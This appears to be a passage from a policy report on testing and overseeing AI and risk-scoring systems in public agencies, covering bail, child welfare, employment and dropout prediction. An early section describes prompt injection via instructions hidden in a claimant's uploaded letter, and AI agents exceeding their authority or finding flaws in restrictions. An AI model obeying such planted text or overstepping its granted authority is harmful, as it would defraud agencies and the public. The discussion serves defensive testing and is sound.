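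Similar cases should get similar results. The test of changing only the nationality in an asylum file works just as well with names, wording and languages. Testers should also run identical cases several times, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the figures for single models are rough, but all six models did worse in Spanish, and a public office that used any of them would give Spanish speakers worse service.

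The system also has to resist manipulation by people who stand to gain from a particular output. A claimant could hide an instruction to approve the claim in an uploaded letter, and a language model might follow it because the letter and the agency's instructions both reach it as text. Testers can plant such instructions in documents and count how often the result changes. They should try many times, as a determined fraudster would. The models in the June test resisted a milder form of pressure well. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, no model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time. But each conversation lasted a single turn, and the test did not include instructions planted in files.

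An AI agent that can send letters or change records must also stay within the authority the agency has given it. To test this, the agency can run the agent on realistic cases in a copy of its systems, make some tasks impossible to finish without breaking a rule, and log every action. By the 3/n formula, 3,000 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 cases a day could still exceed its authority ten times daily. The 2026 tests of public questions offer no evidence on whether agents stay within their authority, because they examined answers instead of actions.

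The agency should therefore also restrict what the agent can do, for example by giving it no tool for changing payments. Similarly, the people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. De Moura reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's own proof checker. The agency should assume that a capable agent could find flaws in the restrictions too, and use separate software to watch for actions the agency didn't authorise.

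## Do accurate predictions produce better government decisions?

An agency that has tested a system on its own cases knows how often the output is right, but not yet whether acting on it helps anyone. For example, a school can correctly identify the pupils who are about to drop out and have nothing useful to offer them. Liu and colleagues, whose review described the failures of Epic's sepsis alarm, argue that agencies should judge a predictive system as they would any other policy change, by what happens to people once it is in use.

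### Risk and benefit

Liu and colleagues contrast two decisions to show when a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because everyone knows what umbrellas do and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it.

Some government decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where an accurate forecast is enough. Researchers in Los Angeles County predict who is likely to become homeless so that outreach staff can offer those people a large cash payment. If the money would keep almost anyone housed, the county only has to find the people who would otherwise become homeless. Few programmes work that dependably, though, and Liu and colleagues describe it as folklore, or informal common knowledge, that social programmes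 often have effects close to zero.

Let Y(1) be what happens to a jobseeker who gets help and Y(0) what happens to the same person without it, where 1 means finding work and 0 means not finding it. X is what the agency knows about the person, and E[… | X] is the average among people with the same recorded facts. Then:

risk = 1 − E[Y(0) | X]

benefit = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Most risk scores try to estimate the first quantity, but an office that wants its help to achieve the most needs the second. In a hypothetical example, an employment office has 300 jobseekers and 100 places on a training course.

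| Group of 100 jobseekers | Find work without the course | Find work with the course | Extra jobs if this group gets all the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Middle risk | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Lowest risk | 85 | 90 | 5 |

An employment office that gave its course places to the people at highest risk of staying unemployed would produce five extra jobs. A lottery among all 300 people would produce about 12, and giving the places to the middle-risk group would produce 25. Perhaps the people at highest risk are ill or have no childcare, which a course can't fix, while most of those at lowest risk would have found work anyway. A more accurate risk score wouldn't help, because the office already knows everyone's risk.

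Since 1994, American states have ranked new claimants by how likely they are to use up their unemployment benefit, and sent those at the top of the list to compulsory job-search services. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, cite a study that used random assignment in Kentucky and found that the programme shortened claims by 2.2 weeks on average. Liu and colleagues add that in the same research, the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, which made the score a poor guide to who should get them.

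People at higher risk sometimes do benefit more from help. In data from Cook County, Illinois, supervising defendants before trial seemed to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among the riskier ones, although the estimated effects also differed considerably by race. An agency has to check whether this is true of its own programme by comparing records of similar people who did and didn't get help, preferably where help was assigned at random.

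An agency may also decide to help the people at highest risk even if others would gain more. Five jobs for people who would otherwise spend years out of work could matter more than 25 for people with better prospects. This choice is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues want agencies to defend it on moral grounds instead of presenting it as efficient.

### How predictable people's lives are

Even the risk may be hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to test how well anyone could predict what happens to children and their families. The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Interviewers had spoken to parents, teachers and the children, and had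 tested the children at home.

The contestants had data from birth to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and "grit" (persistence), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for scoring. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning.

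The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score an R² of 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For example, if 10% of families are evicted, predicting 0.1 for every family gives an average squared error of 0.09. Predictions with an R² of 0.05 reduce that error to 0.0855.

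A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

Newer methods might do somewhat better. But the 160 sets of predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the teams had found most of the useful information in the data. Liu and colleagues cite later interviews with participants, which showed that things the survey hadn't recorded had strongly influenced how their lives turned out.

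The contest covered only six outcomes in one study. The families reported all six themselves, and most of the data was collected several years before the outcomes. An agency that predicts next month's missed appointments from its own records may do much better. Salganik and colleagues recommend that governments check whether a complex model beats a simple one, and whether either is accurate enough for the decision.

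### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts more successfully. Since 2012 it has used over 40 facts about each pupil and school to estimate whether children in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Schools decide how to use the scores. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system ranked them correctly 80% of the time.

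To test whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The state labels a pupil high-risk if the estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, is below 0.785. Pupils close to this cut-off are practically alike, so any jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label.

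Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Liu and colleagues call this evidence of "weak or null effects", but "inconclusive" would be more accurate, because the interval includes both a slight harm and a very large benefit. The comparison also can't show what would have happened if Wisconsin had never had the system.

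An earlier trial of similar systems had disappointing results. The US Department of Education worked with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and randomly chose which schools would introduce such a system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. A year is too short to detect an effect on graduation.

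Perdomo and colleagues also found that the Wisconsin scores ranked some pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore reach these White pupils before the others, even though both groups were equally likely to drop out.

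"Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools" (Perdomo et al., 2023) questions whether the state needs to predict each pupil's risk of dropping out. Facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and poverty, identified a group of pupils just as suitable for help, and adding facts about individuals improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools or districts "provides a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

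This depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. If dropouts were spread evenly across schools, knowing a pupil's school would reveal very little about their risk of dropping out, and the researchers warn against applying the result to places such as New York City. But any agency can make the same comparison before it buys a system.

### Separating the tool from everything around it

The most encouraging result in education comes from a trial of advising at American universities. Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, followed 10,037 students who had low incomes or whose parents hadn't been to university. Half of them, chosen at random, got an extra adviser, who helped them plan their degrees and contacted them when a data system raised an alert. At Georgia State University, 68% of the 488 students with an extra adviser graduated within six years, compared with 61%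 of the 476 without one.

That is a large effect, and random assignment makes it much more credible than a before-and-after comparison. But Georgia State was one of 11 universities in the trial, and across all of them, 70% of students in each group graduated. At the University of California, Riverside, students with extra advisers were five percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled.

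The p-value for Georgia State was 0.018, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.8% of the time if the programme had no effect. With 11 universities, the chance that at least one would produce such a result by luck is:

1 − (1 − 0.018)¹¹ ≈ 18%

However, Georgia State's result reflects more than luck. The university led the project and was the only one of the 11 to run the programme for all six years, while the others stopped after three. The result is therefore good evidence that sustained advising worked at Georgia State, but it does little to show that another university would get the same result by buying the software.

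It is even weaker evidence about the predictions. Most of the extra advisers had 150 students or fewer, far below the usual number, so students might have benefited from the added attention without any alerts. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that the programme used advising meetings as well as algorithmic warnings to identify students who needed support. To measure what the alerts contributed, the universities would have needed a third group of students with extra advisers but no alerts.

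New Jersey's bail reform raises the same problem, and it had no random assignment. In 2017 the state introduced an algorithmic risk assessment as part of an effort to rely less on cash bail. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the wider reforms accompanying them. If judges stop setting bail that defendants can't afford, more people will go home whether or not the judge sees a score. A fall in detention also doesn't show that the tool identified the right people to release, since a state could achieve the same fall by releasing people at random.

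For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, isolated the effect of a risk score by calculating one for every case and choosing at random whether the judge saw it. Seeing the score barely changed judges' decisions overall, and outcomes for defendants hardly differed. This is a good reason not to credit a score with everything that changed after its introduction, though it doesn't prove that New Jersey's tool had no effect.

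The Swiss employment service tested a tool that estimated benefit as well as risk by predicting how each jobseeker's chance of unemployment would differ between programmes. Earlier research had suggested that caseworkers chose programmes no better than chance, so their choices seemed to have plenty of room for improvement. Behncke and colleagues describe a 2005 trial in which a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in several offices got the tool. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* gives the sample as 35,390 jobseekers. The caseworkers did not have to follow the recommendations and largely ignored them.

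The trial therefore shows that offering the tool on those terms achieved nothing, but it doesn't show whether the advice was good. If a tool affects people only by changing decisions, then:

effect of offering the tool = share of decisions it changes × average effect of those changes

Suppose a better choice of programme raises a jobseeker's chance of finding work by ten percentage points, but the tool changes only 5% of choices. The overall effect is then half a percentage point. If about half of jobseekers find work anyway, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point effect, and nearly 160,000 in each to detect a half-point effect. An agency that wants to know whether the advice helps jobseekers therefore has to make sure that staff follow it during the trial.

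### Better predictions or more places

Money spent on improving a model could instead pay for more staff. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when each is the better investment. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off members of a population and can interview only some of the people it serves. It ranks everyone by a prediction and interviews those at the bottom. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it finds:

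V = P(interviewed | among the worst-off)

They compare the two ways of raising V with the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = (gain in V from more interviews) / (gain in V from better predictions)

The agency should pay for more interviews if their cost, divided by the cost of the better predictions, is less than this ratio. Suppose the agency wants to find the 20,000 of 100,000 jobseekers who will be out of work longest, and its model has an R² of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, the formula gives these results.

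| Option | Interviews | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|
| Choose people at random | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) |
| Use the current model | 20,000 | 8,700 (44%) |
| Raise R² from 0.25 to 0.45 | 20,000 | 10,900 (54%) |
| Keep the model and double the interviews | 40,000 | 13,800 (69%) |

The current model finds more than twice as many people as a lottery, even though it leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, so weak predictions can still be useful for allocating help. The extra interviews raise V by about 25 percentage points and the better model raises it by about 11, a ratio of about 2.4. The agency should hire interviewers unless that costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model. It may be impossible to raise R² from 0.25 to 0.45 however much the agency spends, as the Fragile Families contestants found.

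Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when the agency can predict almost nothing, or when the model is nearly perfect and the agency has exactly as many interviews as there are people to find. Most current systems explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and at that level interviewing more people usually helps more than improving predictions. They found the same pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though this data doesn't fit the theory's assumptions.

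The calculation assumes that interviewing someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That assumption is plausible for an offer of job coaching but false for a fraud investigation, where twice as many interviews could double the burden on honest people. The calculation also measures only how many people the agency finds, so it isn't useful if the agency has nothing effective to offer them.

### The cost of waiting

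Agencies often put off acting until they have enough data to predict well. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that waiting can do more harm than acting on poor predictions. In its model, each person has their own fixed chance of "failing" in each period, for example by dropping out or losing their home. While the agency waits, it learns more about everyone who remains, but the people at greatest risk tend to leave first.

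If help works perfectly, its expected value to someone the agency reaches after t of T periods is the chance that the person would otherwise have failed in the time left:

u = 1 − (1 − p)^(T − t)

Suppose a college has 100 high-risk students, who each have a 20% chance of dropping out each year, and 100 low-risk students, who each have a 2% chance. It has enough money to help 100 students over a four-year course. If it chooses them at the start, it predicts badly and 30 of the 100 it helps are low-risk, but it still prevents about 44 dropouts. If it waits two years, it can tell the two groups apart perfectly, but 36 of the high-risk students have already left. Helping the other 64, along with 36 low-risk students, prevents only about 24 dropouts.

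Waiting can even make the ranking worse. Once the students at greatest risk have left, those who remain are more alike and harder to rank, which can outweigh the benefit of extra data. Shirali and colleagues find that the case for acting early is stronger when people's risks are very unequal or the budget is large. These results come from a simplified model, and real help seldom works perfectly. But they strengthen the argument for Wisconsin to use facts about schools, because the state has them on the day a child enrols.

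### Who loses when the budget shrinks

Most of these systems rank people and help those at the top until the money runs out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how such a rule affects different groups as resources become scarcer, even if nobody discriminates within each level of priority.

Suppose a housing service sorts 300 people into three equal bands by need. Group A has 80 people in the top band, 50 in the middle and 20 in the bottom, and Group B has the reverse. The service fills its places from the top band down, and draws lots if it can't serve a whole band.

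| Places | Group A housed | Group B housed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 47% | 40 points | 1.9 |
| 100 | 53% | 13% | 40 points | 4 |
| 50 | 27% | 7% | 20 points | 4 |

As the number of places falls from 200 to 50, the percentage-point gap between the two groups' chances of getting a place halves, but Group A's chances go from about twice Group B's to four times. If Group B had nobody in the top band, its chances would fall to zero while Group A still got places. An official who tracked only the percentage-point gap would think the service was becoming fairer.

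The service could instead reserve a share of places for each band, such as 50%, 30% and 20%. Group A would then be about 1.4 times as likely as Group B to get a place at all three budgets. With 100 places, though, half the people in the top band would not get one. If the bands measure need correctly, that is a serious harm to accept for a steadier ratio. But if they contain errors like those in Wisconsin's scores, strict ranking can leave someone with no chance of help because of a small mistake about their need. Moon and Guha plausibly argue that prioritisation can make people feel more unequally treated, but their mathematics can't establish how people feel.

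### What each kind of study can support

Agencies and suppliers often support their claims with the wrong kind of evidence. The table ranks types of evidence about whether a tool improves decisions, from weakest to strongest.

| Study | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on old data | Wisconsin's 80% ranking accuracy | The system predicts the recorded outcome | Whether acting on it helps |
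| Before-and-after comparison | New Jersey | Outcomes changed when the reform began | Which part of the reform, or what else, caused the change |
| Comparison at a cut-off | Wisconsin's high-risk label | The label's effect on people near the line | Its effect on everyone else |
| Randomised trial of a whole programme | Georgia State | The programme worked there | What the predictions contributed |
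| Randomised trial of access to the tool | Switzerland, Dane County | Offering the tool changes decisions or outcomes, or doesn't | What would happen if officials followed it |
| Randomised trial of rival ways to choose people | None of the studies above | The tool chooses better than the alternative | Whether this holds elsewhere or later |

To justify using a risk score to allocate help, an agency needs the comparison in the last row. It could give every office the same staff and number of places, then choose at random which offices select people by the score and which use a simple rule based on, for example, school or length of unemployment. If the offices using the score did no better, the agency could drop the score and still offer the places.

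Such a trial isn't always practical. The effects may be too small to detect, or take as long to appear as they did at Georgia State. Officials may also pay more attention to a tool during a trial than afterwards, and people in a trial can affect one another. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial, because its limited staff responded more slowly as the number of patients grew. Randomising whole offices instead of individuals makes slowdowns like this easier to detect.

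Some trials would also be unethical. A court can't decide at random who stays in jail, and a child protection office can't ignore a random sample of reports it believes are serious. They can sometimes randomise which officials see a score, provided nobody already has good evidence that the score helps or harms. If several people are equally eligible for the last few places on a programme, the agency has to choose between them anyway, and a lottery is fair and informative. Before a trial starts, the agency should decide what results would make it stop early.

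Where no trial is possible, researchers can look for differences that arose almost by chance, as Kleinberg and colleagues did by comparing strict and lenient bail judges. This evidence may be enough to justify an inexpensive offer of help that people can refuse. It is much harder to accept as grounds for detaining someone or stopping their income. If an agency considers such a decision too harmful to test on a few hundred people, it needs a very good reason to apply it to everyone.

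## Does a human reviewer make reliance safe?

A risk score or summary usually goes to an official, who can accept or reject it before it affects anyone. Many governments treat this official as the main safeguard. They accept that a system may miss a fact, repeat a bias or apply a category that doesn't fit, but assume the official will notice and correct the error.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents often appeal to human rights and dignity, but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either.

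### The case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less carefully for oneself. This bias leads to errors of omission, as when a fraud officer passes a claim with an obviously forged payslip because the system didn't flag it. It also leads to errors of commission, as when the officer stops a payment because the system flagged it, even though a letter in the file explains the discrepancy. When police in London tried live facial recognition, they judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

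Officials also overrule systems that are right, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did. Green thinks the task of overseeing a system is part of the problem. An agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to work out when the system is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction.

However, people don't always defer to machines. In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. So a reviewer who overrules advice selectively may add bias instead of removing it.

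Green also argues that oversight policies protect faulty systems and the people who chose them. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

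Courts can fall into the same habit. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, the court needs a better justification for using it than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

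Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The experiments could start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move on to practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

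The agency should bear the burden of proof, because it claims that oversight works. The evidence is weaker for Green's broader claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms. Some of it comes from experiments with laypeople, and Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County did better.

### Judges with a risk score

Virginia gave its judges a risk score to use when sentencing people for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

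The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had aims besides preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23, relative to older ones. Young people tend to score as high risk, and many judges probably regard youth as a reason for leniency. If so, some overrides that look like errors in a study of reoffending were decisions about what people deserve.

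The Dane County trial allows a more exact test because it randomly assigned whether a judge saw a risk score. At a first hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counts two kinds of decision as mistakes: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaved, and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can directly observe the second kind, but random assignment lets researchers measure how the score changed its frequency.

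Call defendants who would behave if released on a signature "safe". Chance put about the same share of them in each half of the trial. Every safe defendant either gets a signature release, which the records show, or faces needless cash bail, which they don't. So if the score leads judges to release more safe people, needless bail must fall by the same amount:

change in needless bail = −(change in safe people released)

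Suppose that out of 1,000 defendants, a judge without the score releases 750, of whom 600 behave. With the score, the judge releases 760, of whom 615 behave. The judge sets bail needlessly in 15 fewer cases, and the number of releases that end badly falls from 150 to 145, so the score prevents 20 mistakes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the real trial and found no such improvement. The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, but the overall rate of mistakes didn't change. The judge was also not particularly good at overruling the score when it was wrong.

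Removing the judge would have made things worse. The score recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge required it in a quarter, and following the score alone would have produced more needless bail. The researchers weighted needless bail from a hundredth as bad as a release that ended badly to a hundred times as bad, and found no evidence at any weight that the score alone was better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an old language model, and it too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes.

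Part of the score's harshness may come from the people who set it up, because a formula turns the predicted risks into a recommendation based on how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. The original analysis of the trial also covered only one judge. But the result should still be weighed against the New York simulations, in which a model did better than the judges. Neither judges nor algorithms are better in general. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

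### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

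People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. On a test where individual scores typically vary by ten points, people with AI would score about six points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better of people or AI alone.

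The average combines opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

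Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

A little arithmetic shows why a reviewer can make a good system worse. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For a yes-or-no decision:

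final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors and overturns 5% of the correct outputs. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, review reduces the error rate to 14%. If the system is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 7.25%, because there are few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

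c / w > (1 − e) / e

If a system has a 5% error rate, a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. This ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate, so an agency that upgrades its system should test its reviewers again. Reviewers who improved on the old system may now be making decisions worse.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly stopping a payment is much worse than wrongly continuing it, an agency may reasonably keep a reviewer who makes more mistakes overall but prevents the worst ones. The experiments are also limited as evidence about government, because many of the participants were students or people recruited online, and the experiments' results varied greatly.

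Most of the experiments had people choose between fixed options. About a tenth asked them to create something, such as a text or an image. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. This gives some support to having officials draft letters with a language model, but it doesn't show that they would catch the model's mistakes when checking a finished summary.

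### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's errors comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing its child protection hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score estimated the risk that someone would report the children again or the authorities would remove them from home. If the removal score was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

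For a time, some of the data reached the model as zeros, so the screen showed the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They studied 11,802 reports on which staff were free to decide.

Staff used the scores to shift their attention to riskier families, though they still investigated about 45% of reports, as they had before they got the tool. Among families whose correct score required a supervisor's approval, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

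But staff didn't follow the scores blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The extra attention seems to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Some families whose correct scores were at the top of the scale had displayed scores more than 12 points too low, and staff were as likely to investigate them as if the correct score had been displayed.

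The staff had access to information that the faulty calculation left out. They had heard or read the caller's account and could look up the family's true history in the county's records. They had also trained to make these decisions without a score, so they had experience reading those records.

Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the screen wrongly showed that a report needed a supervisor's approval to close, they still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with that label. The study also concerns missing data. It is good evidence that experienced staff can spot a miscalculated score when they can see the correct facts, but weaker evidence that they can spot a flaw in the model itself, such as a bad proxy, because the researchers used the same model to decide which scores were correct.

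Overriding the tool may also have reduced bias. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study which found that the tool's predictions were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overruling them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change the gap between Black and White families.

### A trial of the same idea in Colorado

A randomised trial suggests that people working with a similar score can improve children's lives. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could also see a score that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

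Children in families whose scores were visible later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The county had made better choices about whom to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

The score summarised a family's past dealings with the agency and included nothing about the current report. A child with no history could get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and a child with a long history could get a high score even if the new report described nothing unlawful. Meeting notes suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of reviewing the family's history and left them more time to discuss what had changed. The teams may also have considered whether an investigation would help,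 which a risk prediction doesn't measure.

This is the strongest evidence so far for keeping people in charge, though the main result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers chose the combined index after preregistering its components. They couldn't legally base decisions on the score alone, so they estimated what the results would have been. By those estimates, teams that had the score did better than the score alone would have.

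### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need information that the system doesn't have. Staff in Allegheny and Colorado had the caller's account. A bail judge may have little more than the record the score already uses and an impression of the defendant, which can mislead. When a system summarizes an asylum interview, the transcript gives the caseworker independent information, but only if the caseworker reads it. An agency can make better use of a reviewer's knowledge by asking for a provisional decision before showing the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. The provisional decisions also give the agency a record of how well its staff do unaided.

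Reviewers also need enough time to use that information and the authority to act on it. In Allegheny, staff closed about a third of the reports that needed a supervisor's approval to close, so the extra step didn't stop them from disagreeing with the system. It might have if managers had held each disagreement against them.

Without feedback, reviewers can't learn which of their hunches to trust. A hotline worker who closes a report may never hear of the family again, and a judge never finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. An agency can provide some of this feedback by investigating a sample of closed cases and telling staff what it found. Ugale (2026) warns in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud officers may lean too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know, and an agency can give them the same kind of feedback.

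Finally, the agency has to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Some guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that review is real, but an agency can learn very little from the number of overrides alone. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and two reviewers each overrule it about 5% of the time, one could be correcting most of its errors while the other mostly overturns correct decisions.

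| | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer who overrules at random | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

An agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, then withdrawing them before they affect anyone. The planted errors should resemble real ones and be about as rare, since people who expect mistakes look harder. If one in every 20 outputs is a planted error, planting 60 takes 1,200 cases. If reviewers catch 45 of the 60, their true catch rate is probably between about 63% and 84%. The agency should also check how many correct outputs the reviewers overturned.

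### When there are too few reviewers

All this takes staff, and many agencies are losing them. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". According to Will, Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection still wanted people in the loop, speaking at the same event.

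Rojas was talking about IT and security, where limiting what an agent can do also limits the damage. Those limits don't help much with a decision about a person. An agent that can only recommend refusing a benefit has few privileges, but the recommendation may still be wrong, and someone has to check it.

Suppose an agency must review 10,000 recommendations a month, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The agency needs 25 reviewers, each working 135 hours a month. If cuts leave ten, they can spend about eight minutes on every case or 20 minutes on about 4,000 cases. Eight minutes may be too short to open the file, so reviewing every case that way would catch almost nothing. The agency would do better to review 4,000 cases properly, choosing those where the system is least certain or a mistake would do most harm, plus a random sample of the rest.

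For the other 6,000 or so, the system is making the decision. The agency should say so, and should rely on the system only if the evidence would justify letting it decide without a reviewer.

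## Can the people affected find and correct errors?

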